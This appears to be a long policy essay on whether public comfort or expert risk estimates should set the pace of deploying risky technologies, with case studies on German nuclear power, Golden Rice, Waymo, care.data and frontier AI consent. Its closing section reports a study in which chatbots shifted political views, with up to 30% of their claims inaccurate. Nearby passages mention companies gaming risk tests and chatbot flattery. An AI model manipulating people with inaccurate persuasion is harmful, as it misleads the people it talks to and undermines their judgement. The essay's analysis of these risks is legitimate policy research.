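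According to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis and his co-authors think the public has a limited understanding of how much harm air pollution does. A meltdown is unfamiliar and easy to dread, while a death caused by soot may be recorded as heart disease. Better information might have changed opinion, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed it first by making energy scarce and expensive. In April 2023, when the last three reactors closed, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% of Germans thought the phase-out was wrong. A government that followed public comfort would have closed reactors in 2011 and kept them open in 2023, and neither decision would have depended much on how safe the reactors were.

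### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds children in poor countries and makes them more likely to die of infections. The inventors described the rice in 2000, but by 2014 no country was growing it commercially. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* reports an estimate by the agricultural economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman that India had lost 1,424,000 years of life since 2002 because of the delay. That would be equivalent to about 24,000 children each dying 60 years early.

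Wesseler and Zilberman treated approval as an option that a government can use now or keep for later. Approval is hard to reverse once farmers have spread the seed, so waiting for more information has some value. Assuming the Indian government was behaving rationally, Wesseler and Zilberman calculated that it must have thought approval would cost at least $199 million a year, or it would not have given up such large health benefits. They took this figure as an indicator of the opposition's economic power.

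Working backwards in this way attributes the whole delay to perceived costs, but the crop India supposedly turned down was probably unfinished. The first version contained at most 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene and related compounds per gram of rice, and scientists at the company Syngenta did not produce one with up to 23 times as much until 2005. Breeders then had to transfer the trait into varieties that farmers wanted to grow. Yields in Philippine trials were disappointing. In 2017 Indian researchers reported that the version they had been breeding produced stunted plants because the inserted DNA had disrupted a gene involved in growth.

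The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that these problems, not activists, had kept the rice out of farmers' fields. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied to their own critics in *Golden Rice*. They stood by their main conclusion, but this time wrote that "misguided regulations" had caused the loss of millions of healthy life years. Regulation is a different cause from public opposition, though the two are connected. Politicians may write strict rules because voters are afraid, and strict rules can slow plant breeding by making each field trial expensive.

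Public unease about genetically modified food was widespread. In a Pew survey in 2019 and 2020, 58% of Indians called it unsafe. But the question was about genetically modified food in general, and people who distrust it might still accept free rice that could protect their child's sight.

Later events in the Philippines are better evidence against the opponents. By the end of 2018, food regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had found no safety problem with the rice. The Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, but a court revoked the approval in April 2024 after Greenpeace and local farming groups sued. By then a usable crop existed, and the opponents' lawsuit stopped it. Counting the delay from 2021 instead of 2002 would attribute far fewer lost years to the opponents, but the attribution would be much better justified.

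### How safe are Waymo's cars?

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By June 2026 its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 that average human drivers would have had in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is a difference of 841 crashes.

Waymo produced this analysis itself, but it published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and took its crash counts from reports it must file with federal regulators. Outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation. The result still depends on several choices. The human crash rate comes from police reports, which miss about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also adjusts for its cars spending more time in busy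 districts, but it can't adjust for the time of day.

The average human driver is a fairly easy benchmark to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A careful driver in a new car would do better than average. Waymo argues that the average is still the right comparison for measuring its effect on the roads as they are. That makes sense for a city council deciding whether to allow the cars, but less sense for a careful driver deciding whether to ride in one.

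The data can't yet show much about deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had about three deaths over the distance Waymo covered. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research group that insurers fund, found similar results for a shorter period in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers studied about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. They removed duplicate reports and trivial incidents, then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

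| City | Fewer injury crashes (Waymo, to June 2026) | Fewer police-reportable crashes (IIHS, 2021–2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% | 76% |
| San Francisco | 90% | 35% |
| Los Angeles | 65% | 71% |
| Austin | 84% | 4% more |

The columns count different kinds of crash, so the large gap in San Francisco isn't a contradiction. Waymo's cars there may have had many minor crashes but few that hurt anyone. The Austin result means little, since the institute had only 64 driverless crashes to divide among four cities. The close match on injuries is reassuring, although both analyses rely on mileage that Waymo supplied.

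Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, so nobody can calculate how often other companies' driverless cars crash per mile. The institute's president called the national reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion. Good evidence shows that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on city streets, but it doesn't apply to driverless cars in general.

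If Waymo's figures held elsewhere, every million miles that moved from human drivers to its cars would prevent about three injury crashes. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used a model to compare a future in which companies release cars that are only 10% safer than human drivers with one in which everyone waits for nearly perfect cars. In many scenarios, waiting led to hundreds of thousands more American deaths over several decades. The result depends on people continuing to buy driverless cars after the early ones kill someone, and they might not.

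### Why riders are more comfortable than other people

Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans would be uncomfortable riding in one, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that 73% of Britons are also uneasy.

Public comfort with self-driving cars has fallen while they have built up a safety record. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the research arm of the American motoring organisation AAA, has asked drivers the same questions every year since 2019. Its *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found falling trust in highly automated cars and falling comfort with robotaxis, but rising trust in systems that assist a human driver. The report suggests that news coverage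 of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and making illegal turns may have raised doubts.

The survey doesn't clearly show that the public ignored the evidence, because its question about robotaxis asked people to imagine a vehicle that can drive itself anywhere at any time. No such vehicle exists. Waymo's cars drive themselves only under certain conditions, so a person could accept all of Waymo's figures and still be uncomfortable with the car in the survey.

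Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026. Among those who had ridden in a driverless car, 72% would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of those who hadn't. But only about 7% of adults had ridden in one, and they were disproportionately young, well-off and highly educated. Some were probably comfortable with the idea before their first ride. To measure the effect of the ride itself, researchers could give free rides to a random half of volunteers and survey everyone afterwards.

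If riding in robotaxis does make people comfortable with them, a city that waited for majority comfort before allowing them would prevent the rides that create that comfort. The city could avoid this by allowing a small service first. The same problem could arise with an AI model, but using a model for ordinary tasks, such as planning a holiday, doesn't show people whether it would help a terrorist.

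Three-quarters of Americans thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport, and Batur and Pendyala found that riders were as likely to think so as everyone else.

Americans' impression of Waymo declined in 2026 while more of them considered using it, according to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal*. Their opinion of AI in general and their willingness to use it also moved in opposite directions.

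### California's freeway bar

On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame. The day after that, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

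Waymo replied that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It also pointed to its safety record, but the human crash rates in its analysis exclude freeways, so the 82% figure doesn't show how its cars compare with human drivers there. A car that almost never hits anyone on a city street may also have a specific fault that an average hides, such as failing to recognise a closed lane where people are working on foot.

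The department also had evidence that an earlier remedy had failed. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May over the same problem, and reported that its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times. It gradually resumed the rides from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), MIT researcher Bryan Reimer warns that Waymo's software changes constantly, so miles driven on earlier versions may not reflect how the current one drives.

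The restriction was narrow: Waymo could continue giving more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, and it can return to freeways once it shows that its cars reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This was better than stopping the whole service, which public discomfort could have justified, or leaving the freeways open based on the average crash rate alone, because the regulator dealt with the failure and told the company how to fix it. A viral video may have made the decision easier, but the repeated failures were enough to justify it.

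### What the objectors to care.data noticed

In 2013 NHS England, which runs England's health service, announced care.data, a scheme to copy information from family doctors' records into a central database and link it with hospital records, so that researchers could compare treatments or look for side effects. The Health and Social Care Act of 2012 provided the legal authority. Doctors would have to hand over the data without asking each patient, though patients could opt out.

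Many people knew nothing about care.data, NHS England's scheme to collect data from patients' GP records. NHS England sent a leaflet to every household in January 2014, but only 29% of adults in a BBC poll that February remembered receiving one. NHS England paused the scheme the same month after protests from doctors and privacy groups, and closed it in July 2016. By then, more than a million people had opted out of sharing their data.

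Supporters could reasonably say that the danger to any one patient was small. van Staa and colleagues think better use of health data could benefit patients and research, and note that using the data raises privacy concerns even when the risk of disclosure is extremely small. Losing the scheme probably delayed useful research, though there is no estimate like the German one of how many people died as a result.

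But the objectors were right on several points. *Care.data and access to UK health records* found that the scheme protected anonymity poorly, offered an unsuitable way to opt out, and had unclear rules about who could use the data. Events supported these complaints. In February 2014 newspapers reported that the health service had earlier sold hospital records to an actuarial society, whose members help insurers set prices. A year later officials admitted that they had not acted on the objections of up to 700,000 people.

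The objectors also cared that patients had told these things to a doctor in confidence, a concern that a better estimate of the risk of leaks would not have settled. Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *The social licence for research*, argue that the scheme disrupted what people expect of their family doctor, gave them too little reason to trust it, and left them unsure whether it served the public good. Vezyridis and Timmons, in *Understanding the care.data conundrum*, similarly ask whether information still flows in a way that suits the setting where people first gave it. A woman may be happy for her doctor to know about her depression and for a university to study it, but not for an insurer to profit from it.

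Parliament had settled whether the health service could lawfully collect the data, but had done much less to settle who could buy it, for what purpose and with what penalty for misuse. Those gaps did lasting harm even to people who wanted the research. When the government tried a similar scheme in 2021, more than a million people opted out in one month, and it postponed that scheme too.

An AI company could make the same mistake if people asked what it would do with their conversations and it answered with evidence that its model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Their discomfort would lag behind the evidence on catastrophe but still fit the evidence on privacy.

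### Why historical cases prove so little

People who want faster deployment cite nuclear power, and people who want caution cite thalidomide. Both are real examples, but neither shows how often the public is wrong. Suppose the public objects to 1,000 products, of which 900 are dangerous and 100 are safe. Companies drop the dangerous ones, and nobody writes about them. Ten of the safe ones become famous as examples of needless panic. A historian who studied only the famous cases would conclude that public fear is always mistaken, even though it was right about 900 of the 1,000 products.

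The sample is also biased in the other direction, because the harm from excessive caution is easier to overlook. Thalidomide's victims had names and visible injuries, but nobody can point to a particular German who would be alive if the reactors had stayed open. Historians can't correct for these biases by collecting more famous examples, because they don't know which bias is larger.

Blocking a product also prevents people from gathering some of the evidence about whether blocking it was right, including the record of use that could show it was safe. Researchers could estimate the cost of Germany's decision because reactors had been running for decades, but no country had grown Golden Rice widely enough to measure its effect on children's health.

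Caution may be the reason a cautious release goes well, though people often conclude afterward that it was unnecessary. Waymo's project began in 2009, opened a driverless service to the public only in 2020, and then added cities one at a time. Its rival Cruise expanded quickly in San Francisco. In October 2023, one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and California suspended its permits. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis a year later. This comparison doesn't prove that moving slowly made Waymo safe, because Cruise may have had worse technology, but Waymo's record also doesn't show that a faster launch would have been as safe. Similarly, nuclear power's low death rate comes from reactors with containment buildings and strict inspections, and some of these safeguards exist because people were afraid.

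The case for overruling public fear was strongest where a product had a long record. Regulators could examine some 14,500 reactor-years in 2011 and 271 million driverless miles in 2026. A new frontier model has no record of public use at release, and the record of older, weaker models may not apply to it. Experts who say the new model is safe are therefore asking for more trust than engineers did when they defended Germany's reactors.

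In a fairer test, researchers would list products before anyone knew how those products would turn out, and record public comfort and expert estimates for each. The Forecasting Research Institute has made a start by asking panels of experts and the public some of the same questions about AI. But many of the panels' questions concern 2030 or later, and companies will release many more models before then.

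## Does imposing AI risk on the public require its consent?

People whom AI exposes to serious risk have a good claim to a say in whether companies deploy it. They can't each have a veto, because somebody would object to every release. A decision by an accountable institution, such as a legislature, therefore has to stand in for individual consent. Polls can inform that decision but can't replace it. Experts know more about the risk than most people, but this gives them no special right to decide how much of it others should bear.

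### The argument for waiting until the public accepts

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their family as a drawbridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Almost anyone would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which was then unreleased, but notes that the driver, unlike Altman, asked the people he would be putting at risk.

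A useful AI model offers far more than five minutes, as Häggström accepts, and nobody knows the odds. But he thinks the comparison still favours restraint, because the taxi holds four people and the world holds eight billion. The case for letting public comfort set the pace turns this intuition into an argument:

1. Frontier AI exposes people to serious risk.
2. People are owed a say before others expose them to serious risk.
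3. Surveys or deliberative polls express that say.
4. Therefore, companies should wait for public acceptance before they deploy a frontier model.

### Does frontier AI expose people to serious risk?

Many specialists think imposing AI risk on the public requires its consent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for all 24, and above 10% for five, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. According to the study, many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of such an outcome over five years as intolerable.

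Estimates like these could be far too high and still support the claim, because we normally ask people before exposing them to much smaller dangers. British anaesthetists, for example, tell patients about a roughly 1 in 100,000 risk of death.

It is harder to show that any one model is a serious risk, because each release may add only a little. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI, and put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release. At 2% each, 35 releases would make extinction more likely than not. People therefore need a say over the whole series of models, not only the next one.

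### When may one person put another at risk?

Everyone puts other people at risk all the time. A driver slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die today, and nobody expects the driver to ask permission first.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that each person has a right not to be put at risk by others, then asks what can override it. Allowing any risk below a set probability is hard to justify because, as Robert Nozick observed in 1974, rights don't usually have a minimum size, and stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. Hansson's *Risk* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that exchange is part of the solution. A driver puts a pedestrian at risk, but the pedestrian may drive on other days and expose the driver to the same danger. More generally, a risk can be acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking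 that works to the exposed person's advantage.

Frontier AI doesn't fit this description well. A company in San Francisco may expose a farmer in Kenya to a catastrophe, but she can't expose the company to anything comparable. She might still benefit overall if AI brings her better medicine or higher yields, but adding up the world's gains and losses won't show whether she does. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a polluting plant whose economic benefits to Sweden outweigh the total harm to health. The neighbours bear all the harm and get only a small share of the money, yet a standard comparison of risks and benefits approves the plant.

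Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes sorting people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or decide on it, then looking for troubling combinations, such as a person who decides and benefits but isn't exposed. AI executives decide and benefit, but they are also exposed, because an engineered pandemic could kill them too. Still, they stand to gain so much more than a farmer does that they could find a gamble attractive even when it is terrible for her and they both agree on the odds.

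Under Hansson's test of fairness, strong safeguards and a decent share of the benefits could in principle make a risk fair to the farmer without her ever hearing about it. This weakens the claim that people must always have a say. But a company is a poor judge of whether its own terms are fair, so someone accountable to the farmer should judge them, which gives her at least an indirect say.

### What can replace individual consent?

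In medicine, informed consent includes the right to refuse. If everyone on Earth had that right over frontier AI, and one person in a million objected, about 8,000 people could each stop a release. By the same rule, each of us could veto our neighbours' cars and coal fires. Hansson calls the result a "society of stalemates". Vetoes would not keep everyone safe, because delaying a release also has dangers, and the people who face them would want the right to refuse the delay.

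Häggström accepts that informed consent doesn't work at this scale, but argues that AI companies still need the population's collective consent. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central campaign issue and voters are well informed, and wrote in August 2025 that nothing like this existed. The 2026 American midterms came only slightly closer to this.

This standard is probably too demanding. Few countries have held an election about aviation safety or vaccines. Legislatures set up regulators, told them what to protect and kept the power to change those instructions. Voters could remove the legislators. This is not consent, because people who voted against the winning side are still exposed to the risk, but they do get an equal vote, a public explanation and a chance to reverse the decision later.

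A legislature can repeal a law that authorised a risk, but repeal does little good if the harm is permanent, as deaths from a pandemic would be. Legislatures should therefore require stronger evidence of safety, and perhaps more than a bare majority, before they authorise a risk of irreversible catastrophe.

Most American AI companies may legally release their models, but the public has had little say in whether to accept the risks. California's transparency act, for example, doesn't set a limit on catastrophic risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI technologists are setting risk thresholds themselves, without democratic deliberation. The paper contrasts this with nuclear risk, which governments tried to manage according to democratic values even during the Cold War.

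Communities can sometimes negotiate more directly. IHRB recommends that data centre developers sign community benefit agreements, enforceable commitments on matters such as local jobs and environmental protection. The people a frontier model might harm have no local body to negotiate such an agreement for them.

### Who counts as affected?

In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) attribute much of the principle's appeal to the simplicity of its claim that people should be able to influence the collective decisions that affect them. But working out who is affected is surprisingly hard, as the political theorist Robert Goodin showed in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007).

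Suppose Americans vote on whether to release a model worldwide, and they reject it. Nothing changes for Brazilians, so they apparently had no claim to a vote. If Americans had approved the model, Brazilians would have been affected and should have had a vote, which might have changed the result. The outcome can't determine who should vote, because it depends on who votes. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect, which means giving almost everyone a vote on almost everything.

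Because frontier AI might kill people on every continent, it is fair to count everyone in the world as at risk, though doing so would sound absurd for a town's parking rules. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even unanimous American approval would leave out 96% of the people exposed.

No global electorate exists to vote on AI risk, and governments outside the developer's country can refuse only some of that risk for their citizens. They can keep a chatbot out of their markets, which might protect children from its flattery, but they can't keep out a virus that someone designs with it elsewhere. For dangers that cross borders, an agreement between governments is the closest substitute for a vote.

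Another difficulty is that AI does not affect everyone equally. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss several ways to weight votes, including giving each person more weight on decisions that affect her more, and giving everyone the same total voting power to use on the decisions they care about most. Everyone alive would have a similar claim to a say on extinction risk. Lorry drivers would have a much stronger claim than retired professors to a say on self-driving lorries, though a poll counts their answers equally.

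Future people can't answer polls. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10^16 people could still live on Earth, over a million times the number alive today. But he thinks arguing about them is an impractical detour, since a risk to everyone now living is reason enough for caution. He is right about extinction, but considering future people matters more when the danger is something the living might tolerate, such as a permanent loss of control over AI in exchange for comfortable lives. Someone could represent them, as Wales's Future Generations Commissioner does in a small way, by objecting to choices that nobody could later undo.

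Slowing AI progress could harm some people by delaying new treatments. If people affected by AI have a claim to a say in its deployment, so do patients who need those treatments. Their claim differs from that of people exposed to a dangerous model, because a company that never builds a useful product doesn't wrong patients in the way it would by endangering them. But a regulator that forbids the product takes something from them, and it owes them a better reason than the discomfort of healthy people.

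### Why should a poll count when people can vote?

Unlike an election, a poll can cover AI alone and produce results within a week. In *What do the public think about AI?*, Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia (2023) argue that nobody can make legitimate decisions about AI without hearing from the people it affects most. They also warn that surveys give participants little power, and that officials who consult people only as a formality can damage trust.

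In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He thinks wider participation is redundant because it overlaps with existing laws and agencies, takes a lot of time and money, and is morally short-sighted. He would rather make the agencies that already govern technology more democratic.

His redundancy objection is strongest where an agency already controls releases, as the FDA does for drugs. No American agency decides how much catastrophic risk from a frontier model is acceptable, so a poll on that question wouldn't duplicate anyone's work. Cost is a serious objection to mass participation but a weak one to a deliberative poll, because paying a few hundred people for a weekend would cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

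The worry about short-sightedness is harder to answer. Participants who spend a weekend on one model see its dangers and benefits in detail, but they don't have to weigh it against the health budget or relations with China. Legislators have to, at least in theory, and voters can remove them if they do it badly.

Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, think eight common arguments against democratising AI rest on misconceptions, though they accept that it may have real drawbacks. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, share Himmelreich's concern about cost and prefer indirect democratic oversight, but hope AI will make it easier for large groups to deliberate. Both sides therefore accept that AI needs democratic control, and disagree mainly about how many people should exercise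 it directly.

Some people defend polls because they think crowds are wise. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. For example, if 10,001 people each have a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 49% chance, that falls to about 2%. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that real voters rarely judge independently, and that experts could use the theorem to justify a vote among themselves.

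Their paper is about who should choose the values AI follows, but another of its objections is an even stronger argument against treating polls as a source of permission. Any democratic procedure needs rules, and something has to justify those rules before the procedure can justify anything else. Before a poll is run, someone has to decide who writes the question and whether 50% approval is enough. If the company decides, it is partly granting itself permission.

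A legislature could decide for the public, or it could pass a law giving a deliberative poll authority over AI releases. Jurors are a small, unelected group, but they can convict a defendant because the law gives them that power and sets rules for using it. Without a similar law, even an excellent poll is only evidence of what people want. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes matching a process's power to its quality, including how representative and well informed its participants are. By that measure, a quick survey is good enough to make a company explain itself, but a poll that could stop a release would need much more care.

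### The argument for following experts

People who would rather let expert risk estimates set the pace can argue as follows:

1. Companies should deploy a frontier model only if its risk is acceptably low.
2. Experts judge that risk more accurately than anyone else.
3. The people who judge a risk most accurately should decide whether to take it.
4. Therefore, experts should set the pace of deployment.

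Most people would agree that the risk should be acceptably low, though they may disagree about what is acceptable. Experts are probably the best judges of what a model can do, even if their estimates of catastrophe are unreliable. But Hansson warns against treating an expert's probability as the whole risk, because the expert could be mistaken. Suppose experts put the chance of a disaster at 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their analysis is badly wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and about 10 of those 11 come from the possibility of error. So a member of the public who knows nothing about AI may still be reasoning well in distrusting the experts' figure.

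The claim that the best judges should decide is the weakest step. The philosopher David Estlund calls it the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" (*Expert/Boss Fallacy*, Cato Unbound, 2006). A doctor knows better than her patient what would make him healthier, but that doesn't entitle her to force him to take the pills. Estlund thinks power over other people needs a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept. Even if economists do know best, a reasonable citizen could doubt it, so their knowledge can't justify giving them extra votes.

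The economist Bryan Caplan criticizes Estlund's test in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006). He replies that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that the test is close to circular, since it excludes crazy points of view, and a supporter of democracy could call anyone who prefers expert rule unreasonable.

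Caplan is right that a view isn't correct just because many people hold it, but Estlund's defence of majority rule doesn't depend on numbers alone. Under majority rule, a voter who loses today can win next year with the same single vote, whereas rule by experts formally and permanently places some people under others. That difference matters even to someone who thinks the experts are usually right.

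*Authority and Expertise* gives a more practical reason to resist expert rule. Obeying experts helps only if people can tell who the experts are and what following them requires. If this is no easier than judging the question themselves, they gain little by obeying. On AI, a citizen would have to choose between experts as far apart as Roman Yampolskiy, who is nearly certain of catastrophe, and Yann LeCun, who all but rules it out. Knowing which of them to obey would take nearly as much understanding as judging the risk without them.

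A democracy can still give experts power. Landa and Pevnick (2019) point out that a good defence of direct democracy doesn't automatically cover representative democracy, in which a few people govern the rest. If voters can hand power to legislators, legislators can hand some of it to specialists. Frances Kelsey's knowledge made her good at her job, but she had the authority to hold up thalidomide because Congress had given it to her agency.

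### How much evidence is enough?

If the philosopher Richard Rudner was right, experts cannot avoid the problem of authority by reporting only facts and leaving every value judgement to politicians. He argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgements themselves. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

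In an example from Hansson, a man checks a revolver, finds it empty and says he knows it isn't loaded. Someone then points it at his head and asks whether she may pull the trigger. He can sensibly say no, because he now needs to be surer than he did before, although the evidence is the same.

A test for dangerous AI models involves the same choice. Suppose the test gives each new model a risk score, and we delay any model that scores above a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more dangerous models but delays more safe ones. To compare thresholds, we have to decide how many safe models we would delay to catch one more dangerous one.

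| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models released | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Safe models delayed | 5 of 90 | 27 of 90 |
| Total cost if a missed danger is as bad as 5 delays | 25 | 32 |
| Total cost if a missed danger is as bad as 20 delays | 85 | 47 |

Two evaluators could agree on every number in the first two rows and still recommend different thresholds. The lenient threshold is better if a missed danger is as bad as seven delays or fewer, and the strict one is better if it is as bad as eight or more. Further testing can't determine how many delays are as bad as one missed danger. An evaluator who reports only that a model "passed" has already made that judgment, perhaps without noticing.

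Scientific habit tends to favour the lenient threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that scientists usually worry more about announcing an effect that doesn't exist than about missing a real one. This keeps mistakes out of textbooks, but an airline that suspects a faulty engine should delay the flight before anyone has proved the fault. The public health experts who wanted definite proof before banning leaded petrol in 1925 applied a standard suited to scientific research to a decision about public safety.

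The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let officials act on them. This would help a great deal with the table above, because evaluators could publish the error rates for both thresholds and let a legislature or regulator choose between them.

But Rudner had already replied that scientists must still decide when the evidence for the probability itself is good enough. Heather Douglas, another philosopher, showed in 2000 how early such decisions begin. Pathologists studying whether dioxin causes cancer in rats looked at the same liver slides and disagreed about which showed tumours. Someone more worried about missing a danger than about needless regulation would count the borderline slides as tumours. AI evaluators face borderline cases too, such as a model that completes a dangerous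 task only after a small hint. If they count it as a success, the estimated risk goes up.

Politicians can't rule on every possible sign of danger, but they can decide in general terms how much worse a missed danger is than a needless delay. Evaluators can then apply that decision and publish the borderline cases so that others can check their choices. They would still make value judgements, but on the public's behalf.

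### Can public acceptance excuse a reckless release?

Consent covers only the people who give it, and deploying a frontier model always affects others, including children, people in other countries and the minority who said no. Consent also has to be informed. People who took thalidomide were comfortable with it because they didn't know it could cause birth defects, so their comfort didn't excuse the company that sold it.

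There are limits to what even a fully informed majority can authorize. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues that the logic of democracy itself restricts what people may vote on. A vote to let AI systems take permanent control of the world would be a strong candidate for exclusion, because no later majority could reverse it. Public acceptance can justify a moderate risk that would otherwise be an imposition, but not a reckless one.

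### Can low risk justify a release the public rejects?

Estlund's idea of normative consent might justify deploying a model without the public's consent. In his example, a flight attendant tells an unhurt passenger to help the injured after a plane crash. The passenger refuses to take orders from her, but because refusing is wrong, he has a duty to obey as if he had agreed. If a model could prevent millions of deaths at almost no risk, perhaps the public would also be wrong to refuse it, and the refusal wouldn't count.

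*Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* argues that normative consent can't establish political authority. A simpler problem with AI is that someone has to decide that the public's refusal is wrong. If the company or its experts decide, they have put themselves back in charge. A government could overrule the polls more legitimately, provided it gave its reasons and voters could punish it afterwards. It should also find out why people object. Better information might persuade someone who has misunderstood the danger. But Field Reid and colleagues found that better-informed Britons were less likely to see benefits in technologies such as facial recognition, so officials shouldn't assume that opposition comes from ignorance.

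How much weight the public's refusal deserves also depends on who would bear the risk. Steingrüber and Baum argue that an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce anyone who can easily switch assistants or go to the shop. Similarly, if a new model really endangers only its users, people who dislike it can avoid it, so they have only a weak claim to stop others from using it. Their claim is much stronger if the model might cost them their jobs, and strongest if it might help someone start a pandemic, because nobody can opt out of a pandemic. To know how much say the public is owed over a model, we therefore need to estimate how much it could harm people who never use it.

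## Can public comfort and expert estimates be manipulated?

Expert estimates and public comfort can both be manipulated, but by different people. A company that builds frontier models can distort expert estimates cheaply and quietly, because it controls the tests and most of the evidence. Public comfort has been harder to shift. AI companies and investors spent heavily before the 2026 American elections, and those who wanted lighter regulation have gained little from it. However, experiments show that a chatbot can change people's minds within minutes, and a few companies own chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use.

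### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its usual wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

In the early 2000s, for example, the British government wanted patients to be able to see a family doctor within 48 hours. Some surgeries met the target by refusing to book appointments any further ahead. The figures improved, but a patient who wanted to come in the following week had to ring again nearer the time.

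Companies would be tempted to manipulate whichever measure set the pace of deployment. If a rule held back new models while most people thought AI was moving too fast, a company could win people over by making its models safer or by buying advertisements. If the rule relied on risk estimates, the company could build better safeguards or choose easier tests. Buying advertisements or choosing easier tests will often be quicker than making models safer.

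People who want a slower pace would be tempted too. If releases stopped at a 5% risk estimate, an expert who thinks the risk is 2% would have a reason to say 6%. Forecasters and poll respondents have had little reason to do this so far because no release depends on their answers. Both signals might therefore become less reliable once releases depended on them.

### How far can a chatbot change people's minds?

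Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 AI models on 76,977 British adults in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers used 707 statements, politically balanced overall, and compared the results with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

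The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions.

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in agreement | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Shift among people who initially disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
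| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

These figures imply about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and nearly seven in one designed for maximum persuasion.

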